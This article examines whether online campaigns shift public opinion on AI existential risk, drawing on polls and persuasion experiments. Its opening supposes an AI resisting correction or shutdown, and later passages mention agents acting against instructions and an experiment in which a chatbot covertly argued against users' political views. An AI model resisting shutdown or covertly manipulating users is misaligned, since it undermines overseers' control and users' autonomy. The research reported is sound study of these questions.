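# Can online campaigns change public opinion about existential risk from AI and other technologies?

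## The question and how a change of opinion is measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument is that companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work, but nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intended. A system with other goals and more ability than its human supervisors might resist being corrected or switched off, and humanity might then lose control for good. Writers on the subject usually separate this danger from immediate harms from AI, which people already experience or expect soon, such as job loss, bias, misinformation and damage to children. Experts disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. Some of the field's best-known scientists treat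 it as a serious prospect, while most experts in academia and industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

Many people who take the danger seriously want the public to do so too, mainly because they want laws. Some want safety rules for AI companies and others want a halt to AI development. The signatories of a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, want a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Andrea Miotti, who runs the British campaign group ControlAI, told a newspaper that the public has a "massive awareness gap".

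Their opponents have various reasons. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported at its launch that it would fight policies that in its view stifle innovation, help China take the lead in AI or delay the technology's benefits. An offshoot campaigns for federal regulation in place of state regulation (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025), so the dispute is partly over who writes the rules. Merve Hickok, who heads a non-profit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, objects that the large sums going to both camps have polarized the field at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers'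 dislike of the technology.

Sacks and Miotti at least agree that this sort of persuasion works, and researchers can test that claim.

### From open letters to mass video

The current public argument dates from March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The risks it listed included propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control of civilization. The letter is dated 22 March. It had about 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) covered it a week later, and it eventually gathered 31,810.

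Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a single sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a preamble that DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organizers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion.

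Both documents drew their authority from the people who signed them, which fitted the movement's strategy at the time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, its donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions. In 2025 and 2026 advocates turned to the general public. They sponsored creators (people who build an online following by posting their own content) and bought advertising. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced a budget of up to $8 million for the institute's campaign. Super PACs on both sides also bought election adverts.

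### The chain from a video to a law

A campaign that hopes to change policy by way of public opinion has to get through several steps.

1. **Reach.** The message appears on somebody's screen.
2. **Attention.** That person watches or reads enough to take it in.
3. **Belief.** They come away with a different view, for instance that extinction is more likely than they had thought, or that the government should license large AI systems.
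4. **Salience.** The issue climbs the list of problems they think most important.
5. **Mobilization.** They act on it: they vote, protest, donate or contact a representative.
6. **Policy.** Lawmakers or companies do something they would not otherwise have done.

Some people are lost at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a video reaches a million people, a third of them watch it properly, one in twenty of those changes their mind, and one in a hundred of those who change their mind writes to a member of Congress. That makes about 170 letters. A campaign can also enter the chain partway down, by mobilizing people who already worry about AI. Election adverts may work without changing beliefs about AI, because their purpose is to help or hurt a candidate. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more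 than 300 online video campaigns and found that the adverts often do not mention AI.

No single kind of study covers the whole chain. View counts measure reach but give only a rough measure of attention. An opinion survey measures belief and salience at one moment but cannot show what caused them. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to look at a message and then question them, which guarantees reach and attention and tests whether the message changes belief. A field experiment studies people in conditions close to their ordinary lives, so it also measures how often the message fails to reach them. Whether public opinion influences lawmakers is a separate subject with its own methods.

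*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that compared two of these designs and got very different results. The 3,160 participants were given a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everybody) whenever a conversation offered an opening. After eight weeks, their support had moved by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject inside a survey, which moved their support by 21 points.

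Part of the gap arose because 40% of the people assigned to the quiet persuasion never had a conversation in which the subject came up. But even if all the movement came from the other 60%, their opinions would have shifted by less than 2 points on average. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is much weaker than a conversation devoted to the subject, and anyone who knew only the 21-point result would badly overestimate how much the chatbot could change opinions in ordinary use.

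### Awareness, concern and salience

Surveys measure awareness, concern and salience, which the word "belief" is too loose to distinguish. Awareness is whether a person has the idea in mind at all, and researchers usually test it with an open question that doesn't mention the idea. Concern is how worried a person says they are when an interviewer names the risk. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the problems the person thinks most important. The standard measure of salience is an open question that Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?"

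Suppose a survey interviewer asks a nurse what harm, if any, AI might do. She mentions her son's chances of finding office work and chatbots that talk to children. Extinction does not occur to her, so she scores zero on awareness of existential risk. When the interviewer then asks how worried she is that AI could one day cause human extinction, she says "very", the highest level on the scale. Asked for the country's most important problem, she says the price of groceries. All three answers are sincere, and a campaigner could cite whichever one best supported their case.

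Real electorates can be much like her. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most US voters wanted new regulations for AI. But *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report from the same month, found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. So a rise in concern after a campaign doesn't show whether anyone will vote differently.

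### What an experiment has to rule out

In March 2026 Harvard University hosted a talk and discussion about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Survey organizers asked the audience the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 people answered both times, and that their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development ends in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it.

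The event probably had some effect, since it is hard to think what else could have moved the median 20 points in one evening. The size of that effect is unclear. The audience had chosen to come and started out far more worried than the general public. There was no comparison group that answered the questions twice without hearing the talk in between, and some attendees may have given the second answer they thought was expected.

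Random assignment deals with much of this. Researchers randomly choose who gets the message, and the other participants form the control group. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, earlier opinions and everything else, including things nobody measured. If alarming news about AI breaks during the study, it reaches both groups. The difference between their later answers therefore estimates the message's effect, with some error due to chance.

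A good control group also does the same kind of task as the treatment group, but without the persuasive content. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had control participants chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so that the effect of simply having a long chat would not be mistaken for persuasion. Velez and colleagues used impressions of autumn as the neutral topic.

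Randomization makes the groups similar to each other, but it doesn't make them representative of the country. It also works less well when people drop out, because those who leave one group may differ from those who leave the other. Velez and colleagues assigned 3,160 people to groups, and 2,566 of them finished the final survey.

Participants may also change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants to hear, which is called a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018, *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*) repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers hoped to find. On average this made no difference to the results. Offering money for the hoped-for answer had an effect in only some of the experiments and none on average. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018, *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter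 Demand*) pushed participants towards one answer or the other in 11 standard tasks to find the largest effect such pressure could plausibly have. Their limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are). A more recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the problem is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

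This is fairly reassuring about randomized online surveys, but less so about the Harvard audience. Mummolo and Peterson point out that a participant who sees only one version of an experiment has trouble working out what the researchers expect. Someone who answers the same question immediately before and after a talk can easily work this out.

Effects also fade. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run and summarize randomized trials, describes an experiment with television adverts for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas. His standing with voters was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the adverts ran, but a week later the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The effects of conversations with chatbots seem to last longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. An effect measured at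 the end of a survey is therefore close to its maximum, unless the message is repeated.

### Standard deviations, and what 0.1 of one is worth

Studies of persuasion use all sorts of scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of answers in a group. Dividing the difference between the two groups' averages by the SD gives the effect size:

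effect size = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ SD

In a classroom example from Coe (2002), *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, children who heard a story in the afternoon answered 17.9 questions correctly on average, against 15.2 for children who heard it in the morning. Dividing the difference of 2.7 by the standard deviation of 3.3 gives an effect size of about 0.8, which is large. Effects in persuasion research are often closer to 0.1.

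To see what 0.1 SD means for a policy, suppose that people's feelings about it form a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain point on the curve says "support". If half the public supports the policy, that point is at the average. If a campaign then moves everyone up by 0.1 SD, the point is 0.1 SD below the new average. About 54% of people are now above it, so support has risen from 50% to about 54%.

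On the five-point agreement scale that Velez and colleagues used, their figures imply an SD of roughly 1.4 points. A shift of 0.1 SD is then about a seventh of a point, the equivalent of one person in seven moving up one step, say from "neither" to "agree", while the other six stay where they are. That is a small change per person, but it could still matter if a cheap message reaches millions, and a shift of 4 percentage points would decide many referendums.

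The effect of a 0.1 SD shift in percentage points depends on how many people already support the policy. It is largest when support is near 50%, because that is when the most people are close to switching. If support starts at 80%, the shift adds a little under 3 points, and if it starts at 10%, it adds about 2.

Real answers do not follow a smooth curve either. The single persuasive conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.36 SD, which the bell-curve method converts to a change of about 14 percentage points from an even split. Velez and colleagues found a change of 21 points. They measured the 0.36 SD on a three-question index and the 21 points on one question, with neutral answers counted as opposition. When many people are close to the line between "neither" and "support", a small change in opinion can move a large number of them across it. The 54% is a rule of thumb, and it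 is quite possible that the change it implies is off by half.

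## What opinion surveys show about concern over AI

Americans have become much more likely to name AI when asked what might wipe out humanity. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise awareness of such dangers, asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts them as aware of the risk from AI if they list AI, "robots" or "computers"; "technology" does not count. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) reports that awareness rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026.

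The observatory surveys only 300 US adults, recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys. With a sample that small, chance alone can easily make a result of 34% about 5 points too high or too low. The rise from 12% to 15% may therefore be noise, and the true size of the latest rise, from 24% to 34%, could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The overall rise from 7% to 34% is much too large to be due to chance.

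A harder problem is that Prolific's members are volunteers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American attitudes to AI and leaves out every poll of a panel that anyone can join. It cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organization, put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Careless clicking probably distorts the observatory's results less, because people have to type their answers. But the observatory's author warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and he doesn't think the 34% means much by itself. The trend is more informative than the 34% figure, but it would also be misleading if Prolific's members had become familiar with AI faster than the rest of the country.

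The limit of three answers also means that someone who would have listed AI fourth counts as unaware. Measured awareness of AI could therefore rise a little just because fewer people think of pandemics.

### Worry about AI in general

General worry about AI shows a different trend. Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results since 2021. The table compares the share who were "more concerned than excited" with the observatory's series.

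| Year | Name AI unprompted as an extinction risk (Existential Risk Observatory) | More concerned than excited, all adults (McClain and Park) | Same, ages 18–29 | Same, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 7% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 12% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 15% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 24% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 34% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

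Nearly all of the increase in Pew's figure came between 2022 and 2023. The average has hardly changed since, because a 12-point fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 offset a 13-point rise among adults under 30.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30% to 36% to 47% over the same years. Both organizations therefore find that young people have become more negative about AI, but neither finds the public as a whole much more negative than it was in 2023.

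Pew and Gallup did their 2026 interviews in May and June, before a summer in which warnings about AI agents acting against instructions got a lot of attention. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers that period, found in September that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good. The same pollster had found 55% and 34% in March, according to Roser, so the answers barely changed, though this question doesn't measure views on extinction.

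Levels of concern are harder to compare across polls than trends, because they depend on the answer choices. Gallup lets respondents choose "equal amounts of harm and good", and 52% did, leaving only 9% who saw more good than harm. Quinnipiac's respondents chose between harm and good, and about a third said good. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey center. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), a British-based polling company, the figure was 71%.

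### Why 70% agree and 9% think of it

Polls that name the danger find far more concern than the observatory does. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters about the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and 70% agreed with it. The figure comes from *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, a press release from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates stricter oversight. A year later, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 1,452 British adults to list three likely causes of extinction. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

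These polls covered different countries in different years, but two more comparable surveys show much the same gap. Jamie E and David_Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, showed the statement to 2,407 Americans on Prolific in June 2023 and estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Two months earlier, also on Prolific in the US, the observatory found that 12% named AI unprompted.

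Most of the gap probably arises because the two questions are about different things. Someone can consistently think that AI has a 2% chance of ending humanity, agree that a 2% chance should be a global priority, and still list nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic as the most likely causes of extinction. The 70% therefore doesn't measure how many voters expect AI to kill them. In the June 2023 survey, 68% said that in daily life they worried at most "only a little bit" about negative effects of any kind from AI.

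Naming AI in a survey question can also raise the share of people who cite it as a risk. When YouGov gave British respondents a list of possible causes of extinction in 2023, about 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who later volunteered it. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 38% picking it from the list and 58% volunteering it. Rethink Priorities notes that YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two items each instead of three, which would lower every figure on the list and makes the higher figure for AI more striking. It suggests that people may find extinction by AI plausible only once somebody has mentioned it, or that they may have already thought of it but been afraid of looking silly.

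The extinction statement is also prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It is a single sentence in favor of reducing the risk of everybody dying, so someone with no opinion about AI has little reason to object. None of these polls measured how much acquiescence added. A pollster could measure it by giving a random half of the sample the opposite claim, that AI does not deserve the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. If 60% agreed with the original and 55% with its opposite, at least 15 points of agreement would have come from the format.

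Even among questions that name extinction, small changes in wording produce very different results. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That March, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 41% were concerned that a technology (it didn't specify AI) "will cause" the end of the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between those dates said extinction because of AI was likely. The vaguest wording, "could potentially threaten", unsurprisingly got the highest figure, since it covers even remote risks.

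Answers given as probabilities are no more stable. In an earlier survey, Jamie E and David_Moss found that 66% of Americans would call extinction from AI "not at all likely". When they asked for a percentage instead, the median answer was 15%, the mean was 26% and the most common answer was about 1%, so campaigners and sceptics could each cite a figure that supports their view.

In July 2023, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found that 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac found about the same share three years later with similar wording, but the pollsters, samples and exact questions differ, so this is weak evidence that opinion held steady. YouGov, which has repeated a single question about AI ending the human race, found more concern after March 2025 than in that month. Still, it looks as if most Americans were ready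 to accept the danger in 2023 if somebody mentioned it, and the larger change since then has been in how many think of it without prompting.

### AI among other public problems

Very few people have treated AI as a leading political issue. AI Impacts, a research group that collected the early polls, found that under 1% considered it the most important issue. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants to mobilize the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland). Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people ranked AI as less important than war, unemployment, mental health, climate change and several other problems.

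Since then, concern about AI has become more local and personal. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes growing concern over the past year about AI's environmental effects. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found 79%.

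AI has nevertheless stayed low among voters' priorities. In Jain's poll, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig 2026), a Pew report from that autumn, found that the economy was the top issue for voters of both parties. An AP-NORC survey that EconoTimes described on the eve of the November elections put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. These polls are all American, and the Seismic figures for the four European countries predate the disputes of 2026.

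Jain's numbers can also be used to compare voters who expect extinction with everyone else. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI as an important issue. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI as important, or roughly 7% of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% put AI in their top two issues. Rounding makes the 7% and 5% figures rough, but voters who think AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a top issue. Either the belief is shallow, or people don't see what their vote could do about it. The second explanation is at least possible, since 39% of respondents in AP-NORC's September poll said they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

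The rankings may also understate how much AI matters to voters, because a woman who fears that AI will take her job may well name "the economy" as her main concern. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure, and much less as a problem by itself. If they are right, AI could influence votes without ranking near the top of voters' concerns. But it would do so through worries about wages or electricity bills rather than the risk of extinction that campaigners warn about.

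### Party, sex and income

The gap between the parties in concern about AI has reversed and is now growing. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports from Pew's surveys that 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in 2023, compared with 46% of Democrats. By 2025 the parties were level, with Republicans at 50% and Democrats at 51%. In 2026 the figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats.

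Other questions show wider partisan gaps. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In AP-NORC's poll that month, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

In a 2023 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, similar shares of Republicans (78%) and Democrats (75%) thought that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The parties differed more in March 2026, when YouGov asked about technology in general and found 37% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats concerned about the end of the human race.

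AI is not yet clearly a partisan issue. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, concluded that AI was not polarized. AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but the parties differed over environmental harm and competition with other countries. Voters also don't clearly favor either party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue and 21% trusted Republicans more, while a New York Times/Siena poll reported in Rothschild (2026), *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, found a small Republican edge.

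The change of president can explain only part of the reversal, because concern among Democrats had already risen from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. The Washington Times (2026) does link the parties' diverging views of AI companies to an administration that promotes AI and has undone earlier federal oversight. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, by 54% to 36% in early 2025.

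In the Seismic survey, women and people with lower incomes were substantially more worried about AI's negative effects than respondents overall. A similar pattern appeared before ChatGPT, when GovAI, a research center on AI governance, surveyed 2,000 Americans for a 2019 report. With other characteristics held equal, men's support for developing AI was 0.17 standard deviations (SD) higher than women's, roughly equivalent to a shift from 50% to 57% support. People earning more than $100,000 were 0.16 SD more supportive than the lowest earners, and Democrats were 0.20 SD more supportive than Republicans, though the parties have since switched positions.

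People who worry more about AI aren't necessarily more likely to think of it as a cause of extinction. In Rethink Priorities' British survey, men, if anything, named AI as a cause of extinction more often than women did, although the difference could easily be zero. Supporters of Reform, a right-wing party, tended to name it most. The researchers had no ready explanation, but they suggest that Reform voters may have had room to list another cause because they were less likely to list climate change.

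### Whether campaigns caused the rise

Unprompted awareness rose by 10 points in under a year while advocates were sponsoring creators and buying adverts. This is consistent with the campaigns having worked, but awareness can rise about this fast with very little advertising. It rose by 5 points in the four months after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, before there was any mass campaign, and the open letter calling for a pause came only weeks before the end of that period. The observatory's author, who would have every reason to credit campaigners, guesses that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue systems.

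Pew's surveys provide even less evidence that campaigns raise concern. Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, when advocacy consisted of open letters, and has on average stayed flat since then, while campaigns have used videos and advertising. This rules out a very large effect on general worry, but not smaller ones. Two surveys of Pew's size cannot reliably detect a change smaller than 2 or 3 points, and each point represents more than two million adults. Pew's question is also about daily life, so a person who had just become terrified of superintelligence might give the same answer as before.

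Two surveys came close to testing the effect of the extinction statement. Jamie E and David_Moss asked Americans how much they worried about AI in April 2023 and again on 2 and 3 June, a few days after the statement made headlines. The share who worried at most a little fell from 71% to 68%. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no change. A few days may be too short for a message to spread, but worry barely changed after the movement's most prominent public statement.

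Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British government's 2023 AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that incidents draw more public interest than appeals do. However, the researchers have a strategy to defend, since their own message test favored warnings about jobs and children. Searches also show curiosity, which may or may not lead to a change of opinion.

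Layoffs, or the fear of them, could explain the pattern of concern by age. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, while their general concern about AI rose from 39% to 55%. But a video campaign could produce the same pattern, because young adults are a natural audience for online creators.

The effect of news coverage is hard to separate from the other possible causes of concern about AI, because those causes also reach people through the news. Most people learn about incidents from news stories, and about campaigns too when journalists cover them. A survey that found heavy news readers more worried would not show which of these had caused the worry.

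Hardly anyone collects the data needed to separate these causes. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most AI opinion surveys are snapshots and that comparable long-run series are rare. The observatory's third and fourth surveys were 20 months apart, long enough for several product launches, a change of government and the start of the advertising campaigns. Asking the same questions every week would show whether opinion moved after a launch, an incident or a burst of adverts.

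Comparing places would also help identify the cause. A new model comes out in many countries at about the same time, but an advertising campaign may run in only one. A rise in awareness in the US but not in Canada would therefore count against product launches as the cause. Similarly, data centers affect particular counties and layoffs affect particular occupations. If worry had grown just as much among people exposed to neither, such as nurses in counties without data centers, neither could explain much of the increase. Researchers could also interview the same people repeatedly and record which videos they had watched, though people who choose to watch a film about AI risk were probably already becoming more worried about it.

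Campaigners are in the best position to find out whether online campaigns change public opinion, since they decide where their adverts run. They could advertise first in a randomly chosen half of a list of cities, then survey people in all the cities a month later, using the other half as the control group.

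## Experiments that show people one warning about AI

Researchers can use an online survey to randomly choose who reads a warning, which is much cheaper than randomizing cities. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. All were American except 1,500 British participants in May.

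Some participants read five news headlines that presented AI as an existential threat, each with a short introductory text. Others read five headlines about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that style wouldn't differ between the groups. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting any data, so that they couldn't quietly drop the ones that failed.

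The five extinction headlines raised belief that AI can cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June, compared with the control group. If the answers were about as spread out as those on Velez and colleagues' five-point scale, these effects are a little under 0.2 SD, or a shift of about 7 percentage points from an even split.

The June experiment also used a ten-point scale, and the result there was weaker. The rise was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. Without that correction, three or four would appear significant at the usual threshold by chance alone.

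It isn't obvious which belief rose, because participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Someone who thinks AI could in principle destroy humanity, but almost certainly won't, could reasonably give a high rating or a low one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem, and from May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

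Some of the rise may also have little to do with extinction. In February, the same headlines led to a 0.18-point rise in belief that AI can cause immediate harms, although they didn't mention those harms. Perhaps they made AI seem more powerful in general. A control group that read something neutral about AI would have helped separate fear of extinction from this broader impression.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract from other harms

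Some critics think that talk of extinction does damage even when it persuades people. Hoes and Gilardi cite an essay by Hanna and Bender in Scientific American and an editorial in Nature, both from 2023. These critics argue that people and institutions have limited attention, so speculation about future systems can leave less of it for biased software, deepfake pornography and misinformation. That would benefit AI companies, because their existing products would come under less pressure.

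If this applies to individuals, people who read the extinction headlines should have been less concerned about immediate harms than the control group. The table shows the results from Hoes and Gilardi.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
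| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability of causing them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | No |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | June | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact if they happened (1–10) | May | −0.42 | Just short of it |
| Their impact if they happened (1–10) | June | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven estimates are increases, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in May, as a critic would predict. It narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in June with a larger sample. The June estimate's margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two months.

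The experiments differed in other ways that might matter. Half of the May participants were British, while all the June participants were American. In May each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, and in June everyone rated all of them. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, so a small distraction effect on perceived impact remains possible.

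However, the change of 0.42 in the impact rating is weak evidence. In June, participants rated the impact of existential outcomes about as highly as that of immediate harms such as misinformation or job losses. They probably interpreted "significant" loosely or gave nearly everything a high score, rather than believing that a catastrophe for the whole species would be about as significant as those harms.

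The experiments also leave part of the critics' argument untested. They measured individual readers' worries after five headlines, and people seem able to worry about extinction without worrying less about everything else. But newspapers have limited pages and parliamentary committees have limited hearings, so a hearing on extinction takes the place of one on deepfakes even if every voter cares about both.

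### Longer messages

A one-sentence warning barely changed support for developing AI in an early experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Among people who read no message, 58% supported developing AI. Support was 55% among those who read a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity, and 59% among those who read a sentence about its benefits. Some participants also saw pictures, including menacing robots from films, but these made no difference.

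A later experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, used whole articles and found much larger effects. It surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. Some read a mock news story of about 400 words on AI's risks or its benefits, while the control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The story about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. It also lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points. The story about benefits raised expectations by 0.40 points and support by 0.24.

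The article on risks dealt mainly with errors, surveillance and what students and workers might lose, so its effects may not carry over to extinction. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article. That makes sense for studying how an article affects people who read it, but the effect of an online campaign also depends on how many people scroll past. The control group had no article to skip, so its impatient members stayed in, and the comparison is no longer strictly between randomly assigned groups.

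Support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 points after the article on risks, about a quarter of the change in expectations. Some people may have become gloomier about AI without wanting the government to step in, and others may have wanted regulation already. In a survey of 1,200 Americans, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* found that support seemed to depend even more on showing people that regulation could work than on fear.

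It is also uncertain whether people's feelings about other distant risks change their views on policy. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments on cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites. Some participants spent several minutes writing a story about how the event would affect their own lives, while an AI tool suggested phrases. Others read an expert's story on the same subject, and the rest used the tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

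Compared with reading the expert's story, writing the personal story made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 SD). Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 SD, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16 SD. The researchers had expected a larger change for satellites because the subject is less polarizing. The personal story's effect on how close the risks felt was more than twice as large when compared with the irrelevant writing task (0.80 and 0.90 SD).

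### Asking the same people before and after

Much of the early evidence on actual articles and videos about extinction comes from studies without a control group. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Georgiadis, 2023) reports a study for the Existential Risk Observatory in which 500 American and Dutch participants each saw one media item, such as a short Vox explainer or a video by PewDiePie, one of YouTube's most popular creators. Before and after seeing it, they answered the observatory's usual question about three causes of extinction and estimated the probability of extinction from AI.

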